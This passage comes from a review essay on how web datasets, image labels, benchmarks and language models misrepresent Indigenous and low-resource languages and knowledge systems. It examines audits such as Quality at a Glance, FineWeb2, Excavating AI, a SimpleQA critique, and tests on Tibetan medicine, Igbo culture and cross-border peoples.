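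Good software can do this badly because some languages are so rare online. Suppose a crawl contains a billion sentences, of which 10,000 are in Cherokee. The software catches 95 per cent of the Cherokee, which is 9,500 sentences, and wrongly accepts only 0.1 per cent of everything else. But everything else is nearly a billion sentences, so the mistakes come to about a million. The "Cherokee" file then holds 1,009,490 sentences, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are Cherokee. In general,

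precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f),

where precision is the share of the file that is correct, x is the share of the web in the target language, r is the share of that language the software catches, and f is the share of everything else it lets in. For half of the file to be Cherokee, the software could make only about one mistake in 105,000 sentences. Software that is equally accurate for every language will therefore do far worse by Cherokee than by French, without anyone having intended it.

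Cherokee has its own script, but some of its characters resemble Latin letters, and people use them to decorate English. English written this way was mistaken for Cherokee, and only 16 per cent of the Cherokee file was actually Cherokee. Half of the file for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo.

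Caswell and colleagues then tried to clean the files. One method kept a sentence if at least a fifth of its words appeared in a curated list for the language. Another required at least one word distinctive of the language, and a third used a larger neural network.

| Percentage of sentences in the right language | Before cleaning | Word list | Distinctive words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
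| Aymara | 2.1 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 94.6 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Guarani | 4 | 12 | 44 | 23 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Median language | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

The neural network did best overall but failed to detect English written in Cherokee characters, which a simple list of Cherokee words caught. No method got the Guarani file even half right. The researchers used only clean test sentences to measure how much good text each method discarded, so it is unclear how much real Cherokee, with the spellings people use online, the word lists removed.

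For the best-known audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 language files in five public datasets. Fifteen files had no correct sentences, and fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87 files. The volunteers often did not speak the language and relied on dictionaries and web searches. On one dataset, non-speakers and speakers agreed 79 per cent of the time about whether a sentence was acceptable.

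The audit deliberately included the smallest files, so these proportions don't describe the datasets as a whole. In mC4, a dataset built to train a multilingual model, 72 per cent of sentences were correct when every audited language counted equally, but 93 per cent when each was weighted by its size. Developers who looked only at the second figure would have seen little wrong, which helps explain why nobody had reported the problem earlier.

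Leaving a language out of a category scheme can cause its text to be filed under another language. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, because the software had no label for Twi and assigned the closest match. *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case in the dataset CulturaX. The researchers checked all 654 websites in its Uyghur section by hand and found that about 16 per cent of the data was Kazakh or Arabic. (The paper's introduction says up to 34 per cent, but the file sizes it lists support the lower figure.) Kazakhs in China write in Arabic script, while Kazakhstan uses Cyrillic. CulturaX had 18 gigabytes of Cyrillic Kazakh and officially none in Arabic script, but the researchers recovered 65 megabytes of Arabic-script Kazakh from the Uyghur file.

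One dataset in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit consisted of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Of its 417 language codes, 48 were for sign languages, but the files under those codes contained written text, mostly in English or Spanish. The web pages had probably included videos with sign language interpreters. A developer who counted the codes would have wrongly concluded that the dataset covered dozens of sign languages.

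### Have newer datasets fixed this?

Newer software has labels for many more languages. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, used a program with more than 2,000 labels, including some for garbled text and for scripts that no other label covered, so junk text no longer had to be labelled as a language. They sampled up to 20 pages from each of 653 languages in the resulting collection. On average, 93 per cent of the text was in the right language, and the median for a language was 100 per cent.

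This is a great improvement on 5 per cent, but the comparison makes the newer collection look better than it is. Kargaran and colleagues audited their own work. They usually did not speak the languages, so they looked for clues such as web addresses and country flags, and they left out languages they could not determine. They also found ten languages that their program had no label for, including Gunwinggu from northern Australia. Of the collection's 1,275 language labels, 566 have fewer than ten documents each.

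The program's accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text it is given. On test sentences from the same sources as its training data, it wrongly accepted about three in a million. At that rate, the imaginary Cherokee file above would be 76 per cent correct. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it wrongly accepted about 300 sentences in a million, which would make the file 3 per cent correct. These percentages are rough because the error rates are averages over many languages, but text on the web is surely more varied than either test set.

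Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *CommonLID*. More than eighty volunteers labelled real web text in 109 languages, mostly their own, and the researchers used the labels to test eight language identification programs. They found that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy on web text for many languages, and they call the problem "far from solved". Even these results may overstate accuracy, because the researchers used existing programs to find the text and so missed anything that no program recognises. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) likewise finds that large multilingual datasets are still exposed to identification errors.

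These errors are not limited to Indigenous languages. According to *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), two earlier audits found that only 12 to 13 per cent of the data they sampled for Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy, was correct. The common factor seems to be that little of the language is online, whatever the reason.

### A correct label may not mean much

*FineWeb2* (2025) collected web text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 per cent of these, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. One reason is that little else is online in these languages. Another is that, for many languages, the only clean text available for training language-identification software is a Bible translation, so the software is better at finding biblical text than other text.

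Counting the languages in a dataset gives only a rough estimate of how much Indigenous knowledge it contains. A Navajo Bible is in Navajo, and plenty of Navajo people read it, but it contains little of what they know about their own plants or land. An auditor checking language labels would still mark every line correct. Library catalogues have a similar surplus of missionaries' books. When a Cherokee farmer writes about the Three Sisters in English, the text is added to the English total. Language counts also cannot show whether anyone had permission to put Indigenous knowledge online.

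Dataset builders also have to decide what counts as a language, and they mostly rely on an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that such labels assume languages are separate, countable and mainly written. In many places speech changes gradually from one community to the next, or blends several languages, and some Indigenous communities regard a language as belonging to the land. The paper is a position paper and contains no counts, but annotators' disagreements in Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' project support part of its argument. Volunteers gave conflicting labels to 2,137 lines, and more than half of these conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. Presumably most of the volunteers in the Arabic cases could read the line well and disagreed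 only about its label.

### Image labels

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from WordNet, which groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a hierarchy, where a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written in part by members of the ImageNet team, describes how the photographs were collected. The team searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to click on the ones that showed it. Workers could reject a picture but could not suggest a better word for it. The finished collection had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

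In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, a close reading of the part of this hierarchy that dealt with people. They counted 2,833 categories under "person". Some were slurs or insults, such as "loser". Others named peoples, including "Alaska Native", "Papuan", "South American Indian" and "Lapp", an old word for the Sámi of northern Europe that many Sámi consider offensive. Even when such a name is not an insult, as with "Papuan", using it as an image label implies that a stranger can tell from a photograph which people somebody belongs to.

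To show what these labels do, Crawford and Paglen built ImageNet Roulette, a website where anyone could upload a photograph. A program detected any face in the photograph, and a model trained only on the "person" categories labelled it. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* reported that people were using the site more than a million times a day and that it labelled the Axios journalist "Bedouin".

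Some AI experts complained that ImageNet Roulette gave a false impression of ImageNet, and they were partly right. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The project showed what happens when somebody trains a model on ImageNet's other labels for people, but it did not show that products in use had learned those labels.

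ImageNet's makers responded the same week. Twelve graduate students had flagged 1,593 of the categories for people as offensive or sensitive, and the team announced that it would remove the 600,040 images in them. It also judged most of the remaining categories, such as "philanthropist", impossible to recognise from a picture, and recommended keeping only 158. In a statement carried by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted that technical fixes would resolve the deeper problems.

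Deleting slurs is clearly right. Testing whether a label describes something visible is sensible for labels of people, but it could make matters worse for labels of objects. The test would probably reject the Phoenix students' tags "sacred" and "prayers" but accept "plant".

The clean-up also had limited effect. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) looked at 65 image models trained on versions of the full dataset. Developers had trained 20 of them since the revised version came out in 2021, but only one used it. Some companies had their own copies that still contained the old categories. The revision also retained 25,593 images from deleted categories because they had other labels. ImageNet's makers have no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

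These audits mostly examined images of people, so they don't show how often ImageNet mislabels regalia, baskets or ceremonial plants. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that most images in the popular subset came from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them did worse on pictures from elsewhere. Those findings make errors on Indigenous objects likely but don't measure how often they occur.

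### What filters throw away

Researchers who audit a finished dataset can find text that should not be there, but they need the data from before filtering to see what a filter removed.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a large English dataset, in 2021. Its makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The researchers used a statistical model to guess each page's dialect, and estimated that this filter removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only about 6 per cent in English associated with white speakers. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Both studies are good evidence that filters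 can discriminate without anyone designing them to, but neither measured the effect on Indigenous writing.

For Indigenous and other small languages, the evidence comes mostly from developers who noticed problems with their own filters. Kreutzer and colleagues used a neural network to remove sentences in the wrong language from some of the worst files. This raised the median share of correct sentences from 14 to 44 per cent but also removed most of the good text. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the share rose from 8 to 80 per cent, but the filter removed half of the genuine sentences and left a file that was probably too small to be useful.

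Applying one confidence threshold to every language causes a similar problem. mC4 includes only pages whose language was identified with at least 70 per cent confidence. *FineWeb2* compared models trained on text selected at different thresholds and found that the best threshold for Swahili was about 30 per cent. mC4's rule would therefore have discarded useful Swahili training data that scored between 30 and 70 per cent. *FineWeb2* also used lists of distinctive words to filter text in small languages. These lists were too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so pages were restored if their web address contained the language's name or code.

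Filters can also remove pages written in more than one language. Kargaran and colleagues discarded pages on which most lines seemed to be in a different language from the page as a whole, since this is often a sign of junk. They acknowledge that their collection contains less mixed-language text as a result. Many bilingual people switch languages often, so such a filter will remove some ordinary writing.

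All this makes it likely that standard filters remove a larger share of Indigenous text than of mainstream English, but none of these works measured the difference. It would be better to have people who know the language adjust the filters than to loosen every filter, because a file full of English essay advertisements is of no use to Oromo speakers. *FineWeb2* provides some support for this. Its automatic method beat earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested, but sometimes lost to datasets that experts in a single language had designed by hand.

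### The SimpleQA audit

Developers choose data partly by how much it improves test scores, so the contents of the tests matter too. OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 to measure how often models get facts right. Each of its 4,326 short questions must have a "single, indisputable answer" that does not change over time.

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined every question in the test. They found that 1,356 questions, or 31.3 per cent, ask for a date. Of the 128 questions about Colombia, 117, or one in every 37 in the whole test, ask when a municipality was founded. They traced these to one contributor. Someone who only counted questions by country might mistake this for good coverage of Latin America. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4 per cent of the test concerns the Global South, their term for poorer and formerly colonised regions.

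One question asks what year the municipality of Sonsón was founded. The official answer comes from colonial administrative records. People may have lived in the area long before that and may have their own account of how the place began, but a model that gave this account would be marked wrong, so the official date replaces the other history in the sense described earlier.

SimpleQA tests whether models invent facts, so it needs facts that people can check, and OpenAI was open about its narrow scope. Treating a SimpleQA score as a measure of how much a model knows in general is a mistake.

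Zahra and colleagues went beyond counting and gave each question a score for cultural unresponsiveness. They used six criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points, so that the worst possible total was 12:

- whether the question assumes a Western point of reference;
- whether the evidence for its answer is mainly in English;
- whether it demands one indisputable answer;
- whether it presents individuals as acting alone;
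- whether it omits the Global South or views it through a colonial lens;
- whether it rules out oral or community knowledge.

A program did the first round of scoring. The average score was 1.78, and questions about dates scored worst, at 2.30. For comparison, the researchers put together 50 questions about oral traditions, non-Western science and similar subjects, which averaged 0.64. They describe the difference as large.

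The scores are much less convincing than the counts. Every SimpleQA question received 1 point for relying on English-language evidence, and every comparison question received 0. This criterion accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap between the two averages. Without it, SimpleQA scores 0.78 and the comparison set 0.64, which is hardly a difference. The program also detected no demand for a single answer in 76 per cent of the questions, although OpenAI's rules require every question to have one. When two people scored a sample of 52 questions, their agreement on individual framing and on the Global South was worse than chance, even after they had discussed the items they disagreed on.

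Some individual scores are also puzzling. A question about the year Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry became Speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly scored 7, the highest total any question received, though a parliamentary record is surely the right evidence for that date. If developers dropped such questions to improve SimpleQA's score, the test would contain even less about Pakistan.

Like SimpleQA, MMLU has a narrow range. Some developers have used this exam to choose their mixture of training data. Zahra and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 28 per cent of its questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and that about 85 per cent of its geography questions concerned North America or Europe. The ranking of models changed when researchers looked only at the culturally sensitive questions.

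Tests based on people's preferences can also be lopsided. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Zahra and colleagues found that 76 per cent of a sample of 600 conversations published by the site were in English, while an estimated 26 per cent of the world's internet users use English. The conversations took place some years ago, and the sample does not show how these users' votes would have differed from other people's.

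### From contents to behaviour

Bad data seems to make models worse. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of correct sentences in their audit with how well a model trained on similar data translated each language into English. The rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Translation quality correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66), and most strongly with an estimate of the total number of good sentences (0.73). But 21 languages is a small sample, and a model's users might care about more than translation quality.

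It is harder to predict a chatbot's answers from the labels in its training data. Pretraining normally ignores the language label, so Twi text labeled as Hawaiian can still teach a model some Twi. Wrong labels do harm earlier, when developers use them to decide which text to keep. Even if a dataset contains excellent writing by Cherokee farmers, a model trained on it may still describe beans as a source of protein without mentioning that they are one of the Three Sisters. An audit of the data can't show whether this will happen, because it depends on how the model responds to questions.

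## Controlled tests of what models do with other knowledge systems

Researchers can test how models respond by asking several of them the same questions under fixed conditions, even if they are commercial models whose training data is secret. Interpreting a wrong answer is harder. If someone asks how a healer would treat a fever and the model answers as a hospital doctor would, it may never have learned what healers do, or it may have learned this and still give the doctor's answer by default. More training data could help in the first case but might do little in the second.

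### A test on Tibetan medicine

*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on Tibetan medicine, which attributes illness to imbalances among three humours called *rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*. It looked for ontology drift, a model's tendency to answer a question about one knowledge system with the concepts of another. Its 4,719 questions follow Tibetan medicine's own division into three "roots": the body and its disorders, diagnosis, and treatment.

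The questions come from the *Four Tantras*, the founding text of Tibetan medicine, combined with a Chinese national standard that gives each disease a code. Eight native Tibetan speakers with degrees in the subject recorded what the text says about each disease under 17 headings, such as cause, pulse, urine, diet and medication, leaving a heading empty where the text had no information. Three licensed Tibetan doctors checked the records against the text and kept 467 of the 506 diseases.

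Each type of question gives the information under some of these headings and asks for what belongs under another. For example, a question might describe a patient's complaint, tongue, urine and pulse and ask which humours are out of balance. GPT-5.4, one of the six models tested, drafted the questions and correct answers from the recorded evidence. The annotators corrected the Tibetan and threw out any draft that went beyond that evidence.

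Most of the questions (3,289) are multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones:

- A Tibetan expert wrote a wrong answer in Tibetan medical terms, for instance by offering a sign on the tongue where the question asked for one in the pulse.
- Doctors of traditional Chinese medicine supplied the answer that their tradition would give.
- Biomedical doctors supplied the answer that theirs would give.

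The Chinese and biomedical doctors worked from a Chinese-language description of the patient, from which a Tibetan expert had removed the Tibetan medical terms. They never saw the Tibetan answer. The annotators translated the doctors' answers into Tibetan, and the doctors checked the translations.

The researchers then discarded questions with two defensible answers in Tibetan medicine, and questions that a model could answer from clues such as the length of an option. Finally, a panel of three Tibetan doctors, one doctor of Chinese medicine and one biomedical doctor tried to pick the right answer and identify the tradition each wrong one came from. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed.

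On the Tibetan medicine questions, guessing would score 25 per cent. Without a solved example, the best model, Qwen3.5, averaged 60.55 per cent and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 40.61. Showing the models one solved question raised the top score to 65.90. Scores varied a lot by question type. GPT-5.4 answered 91 per cent of lifestyle advice questions correctly but only 31 per cent of disease identification questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can answer treatment questions using vocabulary and routines from other kinds of medicine, so the high scores don't necessarily reflect knowledge of Tibetan medicine.

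The other 1,430 questions required written answers, and the models did worse on these. The best average without an example was 0.47 out of 1. Most of the models wrote fluent Tibetan, scoring 0.83 to 0.89 for language, but they scored between 0.20 and 0.50 for content. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and its marks for faithfulness to Tibetan medicine correlated only modestly with the experts' (0.35). The experts didn't agree much with each other either (0.42).

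### Are the errors really drift?

Low scores alone could mean only that the models know little Tibetan medicine, or read Tibetan poorly. To detect drift, Zhang and colleagues looked at which wrong answers the models chose. They calculated

drift = log [(C + B + 0.5) / (T + 0.5)],

where C is the number of times a model chose the Chinese medical answer, B the number of times it chose the biomedical one, and T the number of times it chose the wrong Tibetan one. Adding 0.5 keeps the formula usable when a count is zero. Claude had the highest value, 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual for this kind of measure, Claude made about 2.5 external errors for each internal one, because e^0.91 ≈ 2.5.

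Zhang and colleagues treat any score above zero as drift. They conclude that the errors consistently lean towards outside traditions, because all the models scored above 0.48. But two of the three wrong answers are external, so a model that picked its errors at random would make two external errors for each internal one and score ln 2, or about 0.69. They would count this as drift even though the model had no preference.

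Percentages make the size of the effect clearer. Random errors would be external 67 per cent of the time. Claude's were external 71 per cent of the time, and a model scoring 0.48 would make external errors only 62 per cent of the time, less often than the die. Claude made roughly 1,900 errors, so its excess is probably not chance, but it is small. (With logarithms to base 10, random errors would score 0.30 and every model would exceed that. Zhang and colleagues do not state the base.)

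One defense of Zhang and colleagues' reading is that the wrong answers were not equally tempting. The Tibetan expert deliberately wrote a wrong answer close to the right one, while the other doctors had not seen the right answer. A student with a partial grasp of Tibetan medicine should choose the Tibetan option more often than the other wrong answers. If the models mostly didn't, they may lack even a partial grasp. But that would only be evidence of ignorance, and the researchers want to show more than that.

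Their measure of direction is sounder because it compares two external options with each other, so random errors would score zero. GLM-4.7, from a Chinese company, chose the Chinese medical answer about 1.7 times for each biomedical error. Claude leaned slightly the other way, with 1.2 biomedical errors for each Chinese one. Google's Gemini also leaned towards Chinese medicine, so a developer's nationality alone doesn't determine the direction. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese and Tibetan medicine are easy to confuse because they use similar-sounding terms. This is plausible, but they did not inspect any training data.

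### What happens when a model has already given the right answer

Two follow-up tests are stronger evidence because they used only questions that a model had already answered correctly. Both tests were about treatment, and expert groups from all three traditions had to confirm that the treatment options were comparable.

In one test, each question came with three answers for the same disease, each correct in its own tradition. Zhang and colleagues expected the model to choose the Tibetan answer nearly every time, because it had chosen that answer before and the question contained clear Tibetan cues. Four models did so in 72 to 85 per cent of cases, Claude in about 58 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 50 per cent.

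Some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses, though, and a model that had guessed right once could easily guess differently the next time. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A model guessing evenly among four options makes three wrong guesses for each lucky one, so its lucky answers should number about a third of its wrong ones. If a is its accuracy, the lucky share of its correct answers is

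g = (1 − a) / 3a.

Suppose the model keeps every correct answer that wasn't a guess, and guesses again among the three options when its correct answer was a guess. It will then give the Tibetan answer in 1 − 2g/3 of cases. The table applies this formula to the scores on the four kinds of treatment question.

| Model | Accuracy on treatment questions | Lucky share of correct answers | Tibetan answers expected | Tibetan answers observed |
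|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 71% | 14% | 91% | 72–85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 16% | 90% | 72–85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 18% | 88% | 72–85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56% | 27% | 82% | 72–85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 42% | 72% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 43% | 71% | 58% |

Luck could account for all of GLM's lapses and many of those of Qwen, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but it doesn't account for DeepSeek's or Claude's. The estimate is crude, partly because the experts' selection may have changed the mix of questions. DeepSeek's guesses were also far from even. It got only 16 per cent of the diet questions right, well below chance, so something was drawing it to wrong answers. It would therefore have made fewer lucky guesses than the table assumes, which would make its 50 per cent harder to attribute to luck.

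Even so, choosing another tradition's answer in this test is a default rather than a mistake, because the instructions asked only for the most appropriate answer and every option was correct in some tradition. As with *susto*, a patient might be better off with the biomedical answer. The objection is that someone who asks in Tibetan medicine's own terms may get another tradition's answer without being told that it comes from another tradition.

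In the other test, the researchers took the outside tradition each model seemed to prefer and replaced its answer with one that was wrong even by that tradition's standards. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong biomedical answer in 5.8 per cent of cases and Claude in 10.8 per cent, about what residual guessing would produce. DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese answer in 40.5 per cent of cases, too often for guessing to explain, and the Tibetan answer in only 24 per cent. A preference for Chinese medicine does not easily explain this, since making the Chinese answer worse should not make the model less likely to choose the Tibetan one. Perhaps something in the wording of the substitutes made the model more likely to choose them.

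So TreeProbe shows clear drift in one model, probable drift in a second, and a great deal of plain ignorance in all six.

### Can Tibetan medicine stand in for Indigenous knowledge?

Models are unusually easy to test on Tibetan medicine because examiners can establish the right answers. It has a founding text, licensed doctors and university degrees, and the Chinese government has published a standard list of its diseases. Zhang and colleagues still caution that practice varies between regions and lineages, and that their written questions don't test the physical skill of feeling a pulse.

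Much Indigenous knowledge has no such text, and the people who hold it may disagree about who is entitled to state it. Models have probably seen less of it, so ignorance is likely to be a larger part of the problem than in TreeProbe. Drift is harder to predict and may depend on whether a better-documented neighbouring tradition uses similar words, as Chinese medicine seems to for Tibetan medicine. A model that knew little about one people's plant remedies might instead give those of a larger people nearby, which an outsider would find harder to notice than a biomedical answer.

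Tests on Ayurveda, another written tradition, give similar results for accuracy. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) took questions on farming, law, finance and Ayurveda from Indian government and professional examinations. Models did very well on law but struggled with Ayurveda, and they did better in English than in Hindi in all four subjects. The Ayurveda results make it less likely that Tibetan medicine is a special case. But exam scores don't show whether a model's wrong answers about Ayurveda came from biomedicine or had no particular source.

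### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Igbo culture is a closer comparison for knowledge passed on mostly by word of mouth. The Igbo number about 30 million in southern Nigeria, though they are not usually classed as an Indigenous people in the international sense. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions from community sources and had native speakers check each one. The questions cover kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and manners. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts.

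The researchers asked each question in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong answers included Western assumptions, customs of other peoples and generalities about Africa. In the open version, the model had to explain the answer in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist marked eight models' open answers to 59 of the questions, in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two.

On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97 per cent and 26 per cent. No other model explained more than 4.5 per cent correctly.

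The size of this gap is doubtful because both measures have problems. Some of the multiple-choice questions look easy. One asks about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family and then with the household. One wrong option is strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a reader could reject without having heard the proverb. In English, two of the models got at least 99 per cent of the questions right. A single person marked the explanations, so nobody knows whether another Igbo speaker would have been as strict. That person was supposed to score accuracy and richness separately but gave both the same score on all 1,415 answers. Uzor and colleagues argue that a false answer can't be rich, which is fair, but some true answers were surely thin.

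Some gap is still likely, because TreeProbe also found that models did worse when they had to write an answer than when they could choose one. A multiple-choice score can therefore make a model look far more knowledgeable than an Igbo user would find it.

The Igbo language was mostly not the cause. For six of the eight models, the accuracy of explanations did not differ significantly between questions in English and questions in the English–Igbo mixture. Their explanations were less fluent in the mixture, and smaller models sometimes produced only repeated phrases. A model trained specially on African data explained no better than general models, but it was smaller than some of them, and Igbo may have been a minor part of its training data.

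Gemini was an exception. Its average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. One explanation, which the study did not test, is that a question in Igbo makes the model more likely to write as Igbo writers do, who know the customs, while a question in English draws on what outsiders have written about Africa.

Uzor and colleagues also used Gemini to mark the other models' answers. Gemini's marks agreed closely with the linguist's on fluency but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where they were much higher. Developers often use models to mark other models because human markers are expensive. If the linguist's marks are roughly right, this practice would make fluent but mistaken accounts of Igbo customs look acceptable.

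### Knowing a fact and leaving it out

A more direct test of whether models use what they know concerns nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, including the Akha, Lahu, Wa and Kachin. Some of these peoples identify as Indigenous in Thailand. In the 1950s the Chinese government sorted the country's population into what became 56 officially recognised ethnic groups, whose names and boundaries don't always match how people across the border see themselves.

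Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, asked whether models reduce these peoples to a category belonging to one country, which they call "identity ossification". For each people, they wrote eleven open questions about its history and culture and paired each question with a yes-or-no question about a link across the border. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both kinds of question in English and Chinese, in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other.

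Of the 396 open answers, 32.8 per cent reduced the people to a single country's category in at least one of five ways the researchers had identified. The rate ranged from 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 in English to 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek in Chinese. One model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any connection across the border when asked to describe that culture.

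A language model also scored each open answer from 4 to 12 for how well it represented a people that spans borders. If ossification came from ignorance, answers should have scored higher when the tested model got the matching yes-or-no question right. They averaged 8.50 when it was right and 8.35 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. With three further models, the averages were 8.45 when right and 8.79 when wrong, again with no sign that knowing the fact helped.

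This is good evidence that models can leave out facts they would confirm if asked, but weaker evidence that knowledge makes no difference. The yes-or-no questions were about links the researchers had already documented, so "yes" was presumably the right answer nearly every time, and a model inclined to agree would pass without any knowledge of the links. The researchers swapped the order of "yes" and "no", but that doesn't rule out a tendency to agree. They could have tested for it by adding questions about links that don't exist.

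The scores seem fairly reliable. Nine annotators with ties to the communities and training in ethnology marked 144 of the answers, and their marks agreed well with the language model's (0.75, where 1 is perfect). However, the lead researcher compiled the reference notes that both the annotators and the model used, so any bias in those notes would affect both sets of marks.

All five models produced more ossified answers in Chinese than in English. Chinese sources often use the official categories to describe these peoples, so a question in Chinese may bring up those categories, just as a question in Igbo seemed to bring up better sources for Gemini. Asking in a different language helps only if the people who wrote most about the subject in that language understood it.

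The most severe kind of answer replaced a people's culture with the language of state policy on minorities. DeepSeek gave all 14 answers of this kind. In the repeat with three other models, only Qwen, which is also Chinese, gave such answers. "Suppression" would be a reasonable word if a developer had trained a model to answer this way. The tests can't distinguish such training from a model repeating the official documents it learned from, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to know which happened.

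### The tree study and ontological harm

In their study of trees, Haghighi and colleagues apply a more abstract version of the same idea to an image generator that drew a lone trunk without visible roots. They are concerned with what they call ontological harm, defined as the negative effects, often long-term, of systems that narrow the ways people can live by limiting what they can think about, talk about or regard as possible. Even a picture free of prejudice can do this if people who see enough such pictures stop thinking of a tree as connected to anything.

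Mentioning Iran changed only the style of the tree. The researchers then told the generator that everything in the world is connected. Stanford University's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* (2025) reports that roots finally appeared, but the paper describes all the trees as having no visible roots. If roots did appear, the generator could draw them, but only after the user supplied the idea of connection.

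The chatbots behaved similarly when the researchers asked them about humans. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard all defined a human as a biological individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western philosophies. None of the four mentioned a non-Western worldview when asked what worldview someone might form by memorising all the chatbots' training texts. When the researchers asked directly about views from outside Western philosophy, the chatbots produced several, including the Māori concept of *whakapapa*, which relates people to their ancestors and the natural world.

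The chatbots also sorted these views unevenly. They split Western thought into separate schools, such as rationalism and humanism, but put many peoples' ideas under the single heading "Indigenous ontologies". Library catalogues similarly grouped material on many peoples under "Indians" for decades. But nobody had written the chatbots' heading into a list, so they presumably picked up this grouping from their sources.

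These answers show what the chatbots said by default. Their accounts of their own training data are weak evidence of what it contains, because a chatbot can't look at that data and just writes a plausible answer.

The defaults aren't necessarily harmful. Most people who ask for a picture of a tree want something that looks like a tree, and a picture can do that without showing roots, which are usually underground. Haghighi and colleagues define ontological harm as something that happens to people over time, but they didn't study people. To show such harm, someone would have to compare how people think about trees, or about being human, before and after long use of these systems.

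They make a stronger case about software built around a model. They examined the code of Generative Agents, an experimental simulation in which a language model controls 25 characters. Each character's memory ranks events by recency, relevance and importance, and the language model rates their importance. In the developers' example, eating breakfast scores low and a romantic break-up scores high. The program records only waking events, so a character from a people who learn from dreams would have nowhere to store a dream. The dream is left out in the same way as a page that has no place in a category scheme. A more knowledgeable language model wouldn't change that, because the omission is in the code.

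### When critics want opposite things

For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots to complete short stories about characters with South African names, including the researchers' own, and to answer four questions about economic development. Stories about a character called Nompilo Tshuma tended to feature a poor neighbourhood and a family's sacrifices. Stories about a character with the Afrikaans name Schalk gave him a bursary and an engineering society to join. They found that the answers about development neglected explanations by thinkers from the global South.

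The study is small, with 112 prompts, and McKenna and Tshuma call it exploratory. They interpreted the stories themselves and did not set out to measure how often each pattern occurs. South Africa is very unequal, so a story about a poor black family is realistic, although it would be unrealistic to give every black character the same story.

McKenna and Tshuma's complaint seems to conflict with that of Haghighi and colleagues, who object that chatbots treat people as separate individuals when many traditions understand a person through relationships. McKenna and Tshuma also value that understanding, which southern African philosophy calls *ubuntu*, but they object when the chatbots define black characters by family obligation and white characters by personal plans. Both criticisms can be right, because the stories present family ties as a burden that comes with poverty, which is not what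 *ubuntu* means, and white characters have families too. Simply making the models talk more about community would probably satisfy neither group. Satisfying them would take knowledge of particular people, which the Igbo results suggest models often lack.

### Tests on Indigenous peoples themselves

Tests that directly concern Indigenous peoples are less informative so far. *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* (2023) examined how ChatGPT portrayed Indigenous roles in various scenarios, but ChatGPT has changed a great deal since. *LIBRA* (2025) measured bias in a New Zealand setting and took account of whether models knew local words. Llama 3 outperformed comparable models because it handled those words better. However, a model could recognise a word without understanding it, for example by recognising *taniwha* but describing it as a kind of dragon.

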